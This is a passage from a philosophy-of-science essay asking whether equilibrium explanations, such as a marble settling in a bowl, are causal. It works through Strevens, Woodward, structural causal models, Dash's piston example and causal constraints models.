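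Pendergraft compares such an explanation to explaining the state of a gas by saying that it consists of molecules, which collide and somehow produce that state. He borrows Strevens's objection to black boxes, which are explanations that cite only something's tendency to produce the outcome. "It is the sort of system that takes marbles to that spot" is a black box, and not much better than citing a dormitive virtue. Lewis would still find a little information in it, so he and Pendergraft disagree about how much information a causal explanation needs.

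Pendergraft therefore replaces the Causal Process Requirement, which demands part of the actual process, with a weaker Causal Factors Requirement, which demands only some information about the causal factors that bear on whether the event happens. He has in mind something like a causal law for the system, which specifies the combinations of interactions that lead to the event and those that don't, other things being equal. That qualification is needed because a different cause could act as a backup. If selection changed, for example, mutation might still bring the population to its equilibrium. In the two-trait population, the fitness functions provide this information. Pendergraft concludes that Sober's example was already a causal explanation, because it refers to selection. He adds in a footnote that Sober has acknowledged in correspondence that his paper points towards a causal reading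 of this kind.

The argument about missing forces is convincing about what a good equilibrium explanation has to contain, but less so as proof that such an explanation is causal. Someone who holds the attractor account can agree that we need the slope and the friction, but call them the structure of the system rather than causes. Pendergraft assumes that the forces in the model are causes, which is safer to assume about gravity than about selection.

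### Does a description that fits every path describe this one?

"It started inside the rim, and gravity and friction took it down the slope to the bottom" is true of every marble gently released in the bowl. On Strevens's view, it still describes a particular marble's journey and not just the bowl. In a passage Pendergraft quotes about a ball in a basin, Strevens writes that the model describes "this very token process, but at an extremely abstract level". It is so abstract that it fits every process by which the ball might have reached the bottom.

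He is right that a description can fit many things and still be about one of them. "This letter came by post" describes the journey of a single letter, though it is true of millions of others. But "every process" is an exaggeration. The description fits every path that starts inside the rim and involves only slope, gravity and friction, but it doesn't fit the tweezers or the magnet. If it fitted those too, it would exclude nothing, and by Lewis's test it would contain no information about the cause.

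The claim that the marble would have ended up at the bottom from anywhere is a harder case for Strevens. It is about releases that never happened, and it can be true because of something that played no part in what did happen. Suppose a robotic arm is set to check the bowl 50 seconds after the release and, if the marble isn't at the bottom, to fetch it from anywhere in the kitchen and put it there. Our marble rolls down in 7 seconds, so the arm never moves. Because of how the arm is set, the marble would have been at the bottom after a minute from anywhere in the kitchen, including places the slope can't account for, such as the floor. But the arm doesn't explain why the marble is there. If we looked only for the most general true statement that entails the outcome, we would choose the wrong explanation.

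Such backups are a familiar problem in the philosophy of causation. Without the slope, the marble would still have been at the bottom after a minute, because the arm would have put it there. The slope therefore seems to make no difference if we ask only whether the outcome would have happened without it. Strevens avoids this result by adapting a theory of John Mackie's. A factor is a cause if at least one set of true statements entails the outcome and stops entailing it when we remove that factor. The set needn't mention any backup. Statements about the slope, gravity and friction form such a set, so the slope counts as a cause even with the arm in the room.

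We also have to keep an unused backup from counting as a cause, and Hall doubts that Strevens can do this. In Hall's example, neuron C fires and triggers D, which triggers E. Neuron A fires at the same time as C and would have triggered E through B, but C also blocks B. Given the neurons' wiring and laws, we can derive E's firing from A's firing just as well as from C's. Strevens accepts only derivations that mirror the actual causal process, but Hall finds nothing in Strevens's definitions that excludes the derivation from A. Hall would begin with similarities between whole processes. The chain from C to E resembles countless other chains in which one neuron triggers the next, and nothing comparable connects A to E.

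Any way of excluding the arm has to use facts about what actually acted on the marble. This supports Strevens's answer, because his explanation includes the claim that gravity and friction brought this marble down this slope. It also counts against any version of the attractor account that only requires showing that the system would have reached the same state from many starting points. The whole kitchen, arm included, meets that requirement, yet the arm explains nothing about our marble. A defender of the attractor account could add that the structure must be the one that was actually at work, but it is then difficult to say how the explanation differs from an abstract causal one.

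Sober can still insist that we haven't identified the cause until we know which path the marble took. Strevens's procedure doesn't force him to give this up, but ordinary causal explanations don't seem to meet that standard either. Pendergraft discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a fox eats a rabbit in a wood full of foxes. If that fox had missed the rabbit, another would probably have caught it. Someone who wants to know which animal killed the rabbit needs to know which fox it was, but someone who wants to keep rabbits alive will learn more from hearing that there were too many foxes. That is also a causal explanation, even though it doesn't identify the fox.

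## Which changes to the bowl or the starting position would change the outcome?

Someone who wants to keep rabbits alive needs to know what changes would reduce deaths. James Woodward builds his account of causation around such questions. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's different values.

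Woodward (2000) compares an intervention on X to an idealized experiment. Any effect it has on Y must run only through X. Suppose we want to know whether the position of the bowl (X) affects where the marble comes to rest (Y). Someone moves the bowl 2 cm to the right, but also releases the marble 2 cm further to the right. The resting place moves by 2 cm, but we can't tell which of the two changes moved it. To intervene on the bowl alone, they have to release the marble from the same point above the table as before.

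Woodward's account of explanation uses the same idea. An explanation needs a general relationship between some factor and the outcome, plus the factor's actual value. We must be able to use these to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", about how the outcome would have differed if the factor had been different. For the marble, the relationship is that the resting place equals b, the position of the bottom. If b is 0, the marble comes to rest at 0, and if b had been 2 cm, it would have come to rest at 2 cm.

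The relationship can have exceptions and still explain. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it, until it breaks, and we can use that rule to explain the pull of an unbroken spring. Woodward calls a relationship invariant under the changes that leave it true. The marble's rule is invariant under changes to the starting point inside the rim, but it fails outside it.

Woodward counts equilibrium explanations as causal in *Making Things Happen* (2003, p. 6), as Jansson notes in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* (2014). His reason is that a causal explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and we can often show this without tracing a process. Potochnik reports that Woodward considers this an advantage of his account over Salmon's. Similarly, he sees no reason to deny that Newton's theory of gravity describes a causal relationship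 between two bodies that attract each other, even though it describes nothing passing between them.

Jansson uses Newton's theory to raise a problem for causal accounts. Newton thought his laws explained the motions of the planets, but he admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity. His position seems sensible, yet it looks confused if explaining those motions means giving their causes. But Newton may have meant something narrower by "cause" than Woodward does. The same may be true of Sober, who thinks a causal explanation has to show what actually produced the event. Woodward's account also allows non-causal explanations, and he counts equilibrium explanations as causal because they pass his test.

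### Changing one factor at a time

We again release the marble in syrup from 10 cm, with the bottom of the bowl at 0 and k = 1 per second. If we move the bottom 2 cm to the right, the marble comes to rest 2 cm further right. If we leave the bowl alone and release the marble from 8 cm, its position after 7 seconds changes by only about 0.002 cm, a fifth of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

Rearranging the solution from the original model shows why these two changes have such different effects:

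x(t) = e^(−kt)·x₀ + (1 − e^(−kt))·b

The marble's position is a weighted average of where it started and where the bottom is. At the moment of release, the starting point has all the weight. After 0.69 seconds, the weights are equal, so moving either the start or the bottom by 2 cm moves the marble by 1 cm. After 3 seconds, moving the start by 2 cm moves the marble by 0.10 cm, and moving the bottom by 2 cm moves it by 1.90 cm. By 7 seconds, the bottom has 99.9% of the weight.

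The starting position's weight never reaches zero in this model, so on a strict reading of Woodward's definition, it is a cause of the marble's exact position at every moment. As in Strevens's procedure, it stops counting as a cause only when the outcome is described less precisely.

"Changing the starting position" here means putting the marble somewhere else and letting go. If we instead held it at 5 cm, it would stay there. In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger argues that these two interventions lead to incompatible causal models for some equilibrium systems.

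Changing the syrup or the curve of the bowl alters the rate k, but the marble still reaches the bottom as long as k is positive. Making the syrup twice as thick halves k, so the marble takes 13.8 seconds instead of 6.9 to come within 0.01 cm of the bottom, where it still settles. Flattening the bowl makes k zero, and the marble stays at 10 cm. Turning the bowl over makes k negative, and the marble rolls away.

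Changing the amount of friction usually affects only the timing, but with no friction at all, the marble never settles. In the syrup equation, thinner syrup means a larger k and a faster arrival. Like the rule for the spring, though, this equation holds only within a limited range. It assumes that the syrup is thick enough to leave the marble with almost no momentum, so it can't tell us what happens without friction.

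Here is how each change affects three different outcomes. In each row, we change one factor and hold the others fixed.

| Change | Where the marble settles | Time to settle within 0.01 cm | Wall it comes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 6.9 s | Right |
| Start at 8 cm | 0 cm | 6.7 s | Right |
| Start at −10 cm | 0 cm | 6.9 s | Left |
| Bottom at 2 cm | 2 cm | 6.7 s | Right |
| Syrup twice as thick | 0 cm | 13.8 s | Right |
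| No friction | Nowhere | Never | Both, in turn |

The two changes to the starting position affect only the last two columns, while moving the bottom by 2 cm affects only the first two.

"Where the marble settles" can mean its position above the table or its position in the bowl. Moving the bowl changes the first, but the marble still ends up at the bottom of the bowl, because the bottom moves too. The bowl's position therefore doesn't help explain why the marble is at the bottom. Turning the bowl over, removing the friction, or releasing the marble over the kitchen floor would make a difference to whether it ends up there.

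The kitchen floor matters as a starting position because Woodward's definition requires only that *some* intervention on a factor would change the outcome. The starting position therefore counts as a cause of the marble being at the bottom, even though most changes to it have no effect. An equilibrium explanation of the marble already contains this information when it includes the condition that the marble started inside the rim.

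Some philosophers object that Woodward's account favours too much detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if a good explanation answers many what-if questions, the most detailed explanation will always be the best because it answers the most. From a full record of the marble's path, for example, we could work out when it would have passed the 5 cm mark if it had started at 8 cm. But that question is about timing. The marble settles in the same place whether it starts at 8 cm or 10 cm, so omitting the exact starting point doesn't seem to make an explanation of its resting place worse.

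### A bowl with two hollows

The starting position matters much more in a bowl with two hollows. Suppose there is a ridge in the middle, at x = 0, and a hollow 1 cm away on each side. With thick syrup, a simple equation for the marble's motion is

dx/dt = x − x³

An equilibrium is a point where the right-hand side is zero, which happens at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, x is larger than x³, so the marble moves right, towards 1. Beyond 1, x³ is larger, so the marble moves left, back towards 1. So 1 is an attractor, and by symmetry so is −1. A marble placed exactly on the ridge at 0 stays there, but the slightest nudge sends it into one of the hollows.

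We can also solve this equation exactly. For any starting point x₀ other than zero,

x(t) = ±1 / √(1 + (1/x₀² − 1)e^(−2t))

with a plus sign if the marble starts on the right and a minus sign if it starts on the left. The exponential shrinks to zero over time, and with it the effect of the starting distance, but the sign never changes.

| Start (cm) | After 1 s (cm) | After 3 s (cm) | After 7 s (cm) |
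|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.055 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| −0.1 | −0.264 | −0.896 | −1.000 |

Moving the start from 2 cm to 0.1 cm doesn't change where the marble settles, but moving it another 0.2 cm, to −0.1 cm, sends the marble to the other hollow. Closer to the ridge, a change of only 0.002 cm in the start, from 0.001 cm to −0.001 cm, changes the marble's position after 10 seconds by nearly 2 cm. Roughly the reverse happens in the bowl with one hollow, where a 2 cm change in the start shrinks to 0.002 cm.

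The marble's starting position therefore makes a difference to where it settles only through which basin it is in. Citing only the two hollows and the friction is incomplete as an explanation of why the marble is on the right rather than the left, because the same explanation would fit a marble in the left hollow equally well. But we don't need to know which side the marble started on to explain why it is in a hollow rather than on the ridge.

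Whether the starting side matters also depends on the shape of the bowl. We can write the equation as dx/dt = ax − x³, where a depends on the shape. When a is 1, the bowl has two hollows, and the starting side determines which one the marble settles in. If we press the ridge down until a is −1, the marble moves towards zero from either side and always settles in the middle. Similarly, *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) describes a chemical system in which intervening on one variable makes another variable's equilibrium depend on the initial conditions.

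### Do stable systems resist manipulation?

The philosopher Ashton Sperry-Taylor uses systems with more than one equilibrium to argue that some equilibrium explanations are causal. He says the usual view that they are non-causal combines two claims. The first is that equilibrium explanations don't identify any causes, because a system that always returns to the same state resists manipulation. The second is that any causes we find by manipulating the system are embedded in a deeper structure, and only that structure helps explain how the system behaves.

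Sperry-Taylor (2021), in *Reassessing equilibrium explanations*, replies that equilibrium explanations are not all alike. When a system has several competing equilibria, we can change which one it reaches by intervening on its initial conditions or on the process that follows. This answers the claim that we can't find causes by manipulation. We also need the initial conditions and the process to explain why the system reached one equilibrium instead of another. An equilibrium explanation of this type is causal if it identifies conditions we could change to send the system to a different equilibrium.

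The bowl with two hollows meets this condition. We can intervene on the starting position by releasing the marble on the other side of the ridge. We can also intervene on the process by pushing the marble as it rolls. A marble that starts at 0.1 cm reaches 0.264 cm after 1 second. A push of 0.3 cm to the left at that moment sends it across the ridge, and it settles at −1 cm. The same push after 3 seconds leaves it at about 0.6 cm, and it rolls back to 1 cm.

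Social life has examples too. Drivers are safest when they all keep to the same side of the road, so "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria. The benefit of matching other drivers explains why people in Sweden all drive on the same side, but not why they drive on the right, since they drove on the left until 1967.

Sober could accept most of this, because each hollow is only a local equilibrium and his argument applies most strongly to global ones. Sperry-Taylor also applies his lessons to systems with a single global equilibrium, but in those systems we can't appeal to competing equilibria to find a cause.

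Suppose an equilibrium is global, as it is in the original equation for the marble, where the bowl has no rim. Then no change to the marble's starting position would change where it settles. By Woodward's test, the starting position is not a cause of the resting place. If starting positions were the only things we could change, the equilibrium explanation would identify no causes.

But we can still change b. A system with a global equilibrium resists changes to its *state*, such as the marble's position, but not to its *structure*, such as the position of the bottom. The marble's resting place is particularly easy to control this way, because we only have to choose where to put the bowl and don't have to aim the marble.

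Potochnik makes the same point about her coffee. If the room were warmer, the coffee would end up warmer, and this holds whether the cup starts with hot coffee or cold tea. In the usual textbook model of cooling, the coffee's temperature follows the marble's equation, with room temperature in place of b. Similarly, a lasting change in the resources needed to raise a son relative to a daughter would shift Fisher's equilibrium, but a different past sex ratio would not.

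*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for medical research. In one example, a tumour grows towards a maximum volume. Removing about 60% of it at time 10 sets it back by ten units of time, after which it grows along the same curve to the same final volume. A study that measured the tumour soon after the removal would find a large effect, and a much later one would find almost none. To change the final volume, we would have to change the parameters, the fixed numbers in the system's equations.

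However, not every parameter change moves the equilibrium. Lowering the tumour's growth rate in this example only delays its approach to the maximum, just as thicker syrup delays the marble. To change where the system settles, we have to change a parameter that the equilibrium depends on, such as the maximum.

Woodward's account requires a causal equilibrium explanation to show how the outcome *would* have been different. "The marble would have ended up here from anywhere" doesn't do this by itself, because it covers only changes that would make no difference. Once we add that the marble settles wherever the walls slope down to, we can work out how to move the resting place. The claim about other starting points is still useful, because it shows how widely this relationship holds. Potochnik thinks that good equilibrium explanations show both what the outcome depends on and the range of circumstances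 in which it does.

### Is a changed structure a different system?

Jaakko Kuorikoski defends the causal view more fully in his chapter *Explaining with Equilibria* (2007). He writes that "explanations of singular events are indeed causal, even those supplied by equilibrium models" (quoted in Suárez and Deulofeu, *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, 2019). Like Woodward, he thinks we can explain an event by identifying properties of the system that make a difference to it.

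But in another passage, which Potochnik quotes, Kuorikoski writes that equilibrium models capture "constitutive dependencies between properties of a system and their causal basis", rather than causal dependencies between successive events. A wall, for example, depends constitutively on its bricks because it consists of bricks arranged in a certain way. The bricks don't cause the wall to exist at some later time. Philosophers who study mechanisms generally treat constitution as non-causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a defender of the attractor account could use this passage to argue that equilibrium models don't describe causes.

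Both passages make sense if we separate two questions. The first is why the bowl has an attractor at b. It has one because its walls slope down to b and there is friction, and having an attractor there just consists in facts like these. The second is why this marble is at b now. The marble arrives at b after someone puts the bowl on the table, and moving the bowl beforehand would have changed where the marble ended up. By Woodward's test, that dependence is causal. Someone could still deny that a shape can be a cause at all, but the word "constitutive" doesn't settle that question.

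Suárez and Deulofeu reject the causal view for a different reason. They discuss Martin Blaser and Denise Kirschner's model of why some bacteria, such as *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach, can live in a human host for life. In the model, host and microbe have reached an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that natural selection works against individuals that adopt a different one. Suárez and Deulofeu argue that to intervene on this, we would have to change the costs and benefits so that the strategy was no longer stable. But then we would have a different system, and would learn only that the association would not be stable without a stable strategy. They conclude that "no possible intervention is imaginable without destroying the system."

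They also point out that the model has equilibria at several levels, which protect one another. Suppose a faster-growing strain invades and damages the tissue it lives in. The immune system attacks the strain, and the less healthy host passes on fewer bacteria. They ask how an intervention at one level could reveal a cause if the other levels cancel its effect.

This second argument is about a change in the system's state, like pushing the marble part of the way up the wall. The system's ability to undo such changes doesn't show that it would also undo a change in its structure.

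The argument about different systems would also rule out ordinary experiments. We could define a bowl so strictly that moving its bottom by 2 cm produced a different bowl. By the same reasoning, a cup of coffee in a warmer room would be a different system, and nobody could investigate how room temperature affects coffee. In ordinary experiments, we learn what an outcome depends on by changing something about a system while still treating it as the same system, or by comparing two systems that differ in one respect.

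Blaser and Kirschner's model also allows more informative interventions than removing the stable strategy, which shows only that an unstable association would be unstable. The model includes the number of new infections that one infected host would cause in a population with no immunity. This is the rate at which a host passes on the microbe, divided by the rate at which hosts stop carrying it because they die or recover. Above 1, the microbe usually keeps spreading, and below 1, it dies out. With invented rates of 0.3 and 0.2 per year, each host would infect 1.5 others. If better sanitation cut transmission by a fifth, the number would fall to 1.2 and the microbe would survive, but if it halved transmission, the number would fall to 0.75 and the microbe would disappear.

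Suárez and Deulofeu would object that this explains why an association breaks down, but the question was why such associations persist. They accept causal stories about particular microbes but deny that these stories explain the general pattern. On Woodward's account, however, explaining why the microbe persists includes saying what would have stopped it from persisting, so the same threshold is relevant to both questions. And even if they are right about the general pattern, Sober's original claim was about explaining the state of one particular population. We can ask what would have had to be different for a particular population, or a particular marble, to end up somewhere else.

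## Can a system's equilibrium be written as a causal model?

Suárez and Deulofeu doubted that we can intervene on a stable system without destroying it. Computer scientists and statisticians have asked a more precise question, whether a single causal model can describe both the state a system settles in when left alone and the states it settles in when someone intervenes. For some systems it can, and one of the conditions is close to the feature that led Sober to deny that equilibrium explanations are causal.

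### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. To model an intervention that fixes a variable, we replace that variable's equation and leave the others unchanged. This makes Woodward's idea of an intervention precise enough to calculate with.

Suppose a heavy bowl stands on a motorized tray, which carries it to the position s shown on a dial. Let B be the position of the bottom of the bowl and X the marble's resting place. The model is

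B = s

X = B

With the dial at 2 cm, the bowl and the marble both end up at 2 cm. If someone locks the tray at 4 cm, we replace the first equation with B = 4, and the marble settles at 4 cm too. If someone instead holds the marble at 5 cm, we replace the second equation with X = 5, and the bowl stays at 2 cm. In a structural causal model, unlike in ordinary algebra, X = B and B = X are different equations. If we had written B = X, the model would wrongly imply that holding the marble at 5 cm moves the bowl there.

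Now suppose the dial controls an arm that pushes the marble to s, and the bowl is light and slides until its bottom is under the marble. In this device, too, the marble and the bottom of the bowl end up at s from many starting positions, so the two devices can have the same attractor and basin. But locking the bowl at 4 cm moves the marble only in the first device. Someone who knows only the attractor and the basin can't work out what moving the bowl would do.

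### From equations of motion to a causal model

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show how to derive such a model from the equations that describe a system's motion. For the first device, these are

dx/dt = −k(x − b)

db/dt = −h(b − s)

where h determines how fast the tray moves. At equilibrium nothing changes, so both left-hand sides are zero, and we get 0 = b − x and 0 = s − b. This step loses information. If someone holds the marble at 5 cm, nothing in these two equations shows which of them we should replace. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. The first belongs to the marble and the second to the bowl.

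In their framework, an intervention holds a variable at a constant value from the start onward. They imagine a device that monitors the variable and pushes it back whenever it strays from that value, and they take the limit in which the push overrides every other influence.

The method requires two kinds of stability. A system is *stable* if it converges to the same state from every starting state. It is *structurally stable* if, for each variable, the system also converges to a single state when we hold that variable's direct causes (and perhaps some other variables) at any values. The variable's structural equation must give the value at which it settles for given values of its direct causes.

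If a system is structurally stable both with and without an intervention, we get the same causal model whether we derive the model and then intervene on it, or intervene on the moving system and then derive the model. If the system is also stable under the intervention, the model's only solution is the state in which the system settles. Mooij and colleagues require convergence from every starting state to keep the exposition simple, but they note that a limited range of starting states would be enough, so a bowl with a rim isn't a problem.

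### Two masses on three springs

Their main example is a row of masses joined by springs between two walls, with friction. We can work through a case with two masses, where the walls are at 0 and 12 cm and each of the three springs has a natural length of 3 cm and a stiffness of 1. Q₁ and Q₂ are the positions of the masses.

The middle spring pulls the first mass to the right in proportion to its stretch, which is Q₂ − Q₁ − 3. The left-hand spring pulls it to the left in proportion to Q₁ − 3. Friction opposes its velocity v₁ with strength f. Its momentum p₁ therefore changes at the rate

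dp₁/dt = (Q₂ − Q₁ − 3) − (Q₁ − 3) − f·v₁

When the mass is at rest, its velocity is zero and its momentum is constant, so the friction term and the left-hand side both disappear:

0 = (Q₂ − Q₁ − 3) − (Q₁ − 3) = Q₂ − 2Q₁

The same steps for the second mass give

0 = (12 − Q₂ − 3) − (Q₂ − Q₁ − 3) = 12 + Q₁ − 2Q₂

We label the first equation with Q₁ and the second with Q₂, and solve each for its own variable:

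Q₁ = Q₂/2

Q₂ = (Q₁ + 12)/2

Solving these structural equations together gives positions of 4 and 8 cm for the masses, which divide the space between the walls into three equal parts.

To predict what happens if someone holds the second mass at 10 cm, we replace the second equation with Q₂ = 10. The first equation then gives Q₁ = 5. This is correct because, with the masses at 5 and 10 cm, the left-hand and middle springs are both stretched by 2 cm, so they pull equally hard on the first mass and it stays where it is.

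| Change | First mass rests at | Second mass rests at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Hold the second mass at 10 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| Hold the first mass at 6 cm | 6 cm | 9 cm |
| Make the left-hand spring three times as stiff | 3.4 cm | 7.7 cm |
| Double the friction | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Release both masses from somewhere else | 4 cm | 8 cm |

Each mass's position appears in the other's equation, so the model contains a causal loop. The equations describe how the place where one mass settles depends on where the other is, so the loop doesn't require two events that each come before the other. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) mentions another way to read such loops, as rules for calculating each variable's next value from the present ones. It considers loops appropriate when we are interested in equilibrium or measure less often than the feedback acts,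 as with some hormones.

Neither friction nor the weights of the masses appear in the structural equations. Like the marble, the masses need some friction to settle, but its strength affects only how long they take. Systems that move quite differently can therefore share one causal model. Mooij and colleagues point out that if the ends of the chain were free instead of attached to the walls, the system would no longer meet their definition of stability.

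### What becomes of Sober's argument?

The starting positions don't appear in the structural equations either. Independence from the starting point led Sober to deny that Fisher's explanation is causal, but Mooij and colleagues need this kind of independence to construct a causal model. Suppose we held the second mass at 10 cm and the first settled at 5 cm after one release and at 6 cm after another. Then Q₂ = 10 would not determine a value for Q₁, so we could not write Q₁ as a function of Q₂. Their condition is stricter than Sober's description of a global equilibrium, since the final state must not depend on the starting state, whether or not someone is holding part of the system.

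So we can't infer that an equilibrium has no causes from the fact that the starting state isn't one of them.

Sober can still insist that a causal explanation has to show what actually produced the outcome. The two structural equations don't, since they contain no times and describe no movement. He could accept the derivation, agree that moving one mass would move the other, and still deny that we have causally explained why the first mass is at 4 cm. Mooij and colleagues prove that a model of resting states can correctly predict the effects of interventions. A theorem can't settle the old philosophical question of whether that is enough for a causal *explanation*.

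The labels come from the equations of motion, which already assign a separate mechanism to each variable, and not from equilibrium mathematics alone. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) draws a similar distinction for statistical mechanics, where equilibrium equations summarize a system's long-run behaviour. These equations don't directly encode causal relations, but they can be interpreted causally under certain conditions. The work covers systems with random disturbances, which may never come to rest but can settle into a stable probability distribution, and examines how an intervention changes that distribution. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) also describes work by Ryan and Dablander on estimating the long-term effects of interventions from cross-sectional data, which record each subject at only one time.

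### Settling first or intervening first

In the springs example, we get the same model whether we let the system settle and then intervene on the resulting equations, or intervene first and then let it settle. *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash 2003) shows that for some systems the two orders give different models.

His example is a gas in a cylinder under a movable piston with a weight on top. Suppose the weight W is 100 newtons, there is no air above the piston, and the piston rests at a height H of 20 cm. At a constant temperature, halving the volume of the gas doubles its pressure, so the upward force F on the piston is 2000/H newtons, with H in cm.

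While the piston is moving, its height determines the force, and the difference between the force and the weight accelerates the piston. Once it has settled, the force equals the weight. The procedure Dash examines then works out afresh which equation belongs to which variable, and the only consistent assignment is

F = W

H = 2000/F

In this model, the weight determines the force F, and F determines the height H. The model correctly predicts the effects of changing the weight. If we double the weight to 200 newtons, F rises to 200 newtons and H falls to 10 cm.

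Now suppose we remove the extra weight and fix the piston at 10 cm with pins through the cylinder wall. In the equilibrium model, we replace the second equation with H = 10, and the first still gives a force of 100 newtons. But the real gas has been squeezed into half its volume, so it pushes up with 200 newtons. The weight pushes down with 100, and the pins supply the other 100. We get the right answer if we intervene first and then let the system settle, because the pins replace the balance between force and weight while the gas law still holds.

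A second intervention goes wrong more badly. Suppose someone wants to lower the piston and sees that, in the equilibrium model, a larger force goes with a smaller height. They push up on the piston from below with a movable stage that keeps the total upward force at 150 newtons. The model predicts that the piston will settle at 13.3 cm. In fact, the upward force exceeds the downward force of 100 newtons and drives the piston out of the cylinder. Dash asks us to imagine the same mistake with patients' cancer levels.

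This doesn't contradict the theorem about springs, because structural stability requires the piston to settle when we hold its direct causes fixed, and with the force held at 150 newtons it never settles. If we leave out the force and write only H = 2000/W, pinning the piston gives the same result in either order. Dash finds it disturbing that adding detail to a correct model can make it unreliable. His simulations also showed that the problem affects causal models learned from data. Given data from pistons that have settled, a program that infers causes from statistical patterns can recover the model in which force determines height, which wrongly predicts the effect of pinning the piston.

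Weinberger replies that a causal model can be adequate even if it fails to predict the effects of fixing one particular variable. He sees no reason to prefer the model of a piston held in place to the model of one free to move. This seems right as a defence of the equilibrium model, which correctly describes what changing the weight would do. But it doesn't much help someone who has only that model and is about to pin the piston in place, because they need to know in advance which interventions the model covers.

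### Three ways to lower the water in a bath

Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, traces the difficulty to the instruction "set this variable to this value", which can be ambiguous at equilibrium. His example is a bath with the tap running and the drain open, where the water rises until it flows out as fast as it flows in. Three equations describe the bath at equilibrium: outflow equals inflow, outflow is proportional to the drain's area times the square root of the pressure, and pressure is proportional to depth times gravity.

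In units where the drain's area and gravity are both 1, an inflow of 2 gives an outflow of 2, a pressure of 4 and a depth of 4. Here are three ways to reduce the depth to 1, each of which replaces a different equation.

| Intervention | Equation it replaces | Outflow through drain | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut the bath down so that it overflows | Outflow equals inflow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
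| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | Outflow depends on pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seal the bath at that height and keep it full | Pressure depends on depth | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The question "What would happen if the depth were 1?" therefore has no single answer. Mooij proposes that we specify both the variable we set and the equation we replace. An ordinary structural causal model can't express the difference, because it allows only one equation for each variable. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) similarly concludes that a graph of the statistical dependencies in a settled bath has no causal interpretation on its own, because it doesn't specify which experiment counts as an intervention on the depth.

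Other changes to the bath have unambiguous but surprising effects. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) explains that changing gravity affects neither the pressure at the drain nor the outflow at equilibrium, though we might expect weaker gravity to lower the pressure. On a planet with half the gravity, the water would still have to leave as fast as it arrives, which takes the same pressure as before, so the bath would fill to twice the depth. We can derive this directly from the equilibrium equations, but not from a record of the water's rise in one bath on Earth.

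### When the starting state still matters

So far, each system has settled in a state that doesn't depend on where it started. But if we release a marble in a long, level gutter full of syrup, its resting place depends partly on its starting position. The marble slides down to the lowest line from either side, but nothing moves it along the gutter, so it comes to rest as far along as it was when we released it.

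*Beyond Structural Causal Models*, by Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Joris Mooij, examines a common chemical reaction that behaves this way. An enzyme binds to a substance called the substrate to form a complex, which then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. Substrate flows in steadily and product flows out. The reaction never creates or destroys enzyme, so the total amount, free and bound, stays what it was at the start.

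Write S, E and C for the concentrations of substrate, free enzyme and complex at equilibrium. With the reaction rates that Blom and colleagues use in their simulations, the method for the springs gives these structural equations:

S = (0.4 + 0.3C)/E

E = 1.4C/S

C = SE/1.4

The second and third equations are the same equation rearranged. That leaves two independent equations for three unknowns, so there are many solutions. The substrate settles at 0.80 if the total enzyme is 1 and at 0.31 if it is 2, but the equations don't determine which will happen.

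We can't fix this by choosing better equations. If we hold every concentration but one fixed, the value where that one settles determines its structural equation. Doing this for each concentration in turn gives the equations above, plus one for the product. Blom and colleagues therefore prove that no structural causal model with these variables can completely describe where the reaction settles.

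They propose a more general kind of model, which they call a causal constraints model. It drops the rule of one equation per variable. Instead, it lists constraints and specifies the interventions under which each one holds. In a market, for example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. For the enzyme, they add the constraint

C + E = c₀ + e₀

where c₀ and e₀ are the starting concentrations. This holds unless an experimenter controls C or E directly, which would mean adding or removing enzyme. They also need a further constraint for when someone holds C fixed.

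Some constraints, such as the gas law, hold under every intervention. If the model had included the gas law, we could not have concluded that the gas in the pinned cylinder pushes up with only 100 newtons. A causal constraints model can also have no solution when a system never settles, as in a standard model of predators and prey whose numbers usually rise and fall forever. A structural causal model of the same populations still has a solution, because its solutions include any state in which the populations would stay if they started there.

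Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system whose equations of motion have a unique solution from each starting state under every intervention. This is a modest result, because the model in their proof is close to a table of where the system settles under each intervention. They admit it isn't compact and give a better method for systems like the enzyme reaction. Causal constraints models also lack the simple graphs that make structural causal models easy to use, and Mooij's 2026 framework is partly an attempt to recover such graphs by giving up some generality.

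If nobody can intervene on the complex, an ordinary structural causal model is enough after all. The equation for free enzyme becomes

E = 1.4(c₀ + e₀)/(1.4 + S)

The resting state now depends on the total amount of enzyme at the start as well as the substrate, so both appear on the right-hand side. The starting positions did not appear there in the springs example, because the masses would have settled at 4 and 8 cm wherever we released them.

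## Are the bowl's shape and the starting position themselves causes?

In a structural equation, everything an outcome depends on goes on the right-hand side and counts as a cause in the same sense. In everyday speech, we say that striking a match caused it to light, but we rarely mention the oxygen in the room. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a real difference between the strike and the oxygen. For the marble, we have to decide how precisely to describe its starting position when we call that a cause, and whether the shape of the bowl is a cause at all.

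### How specific should a cause be?

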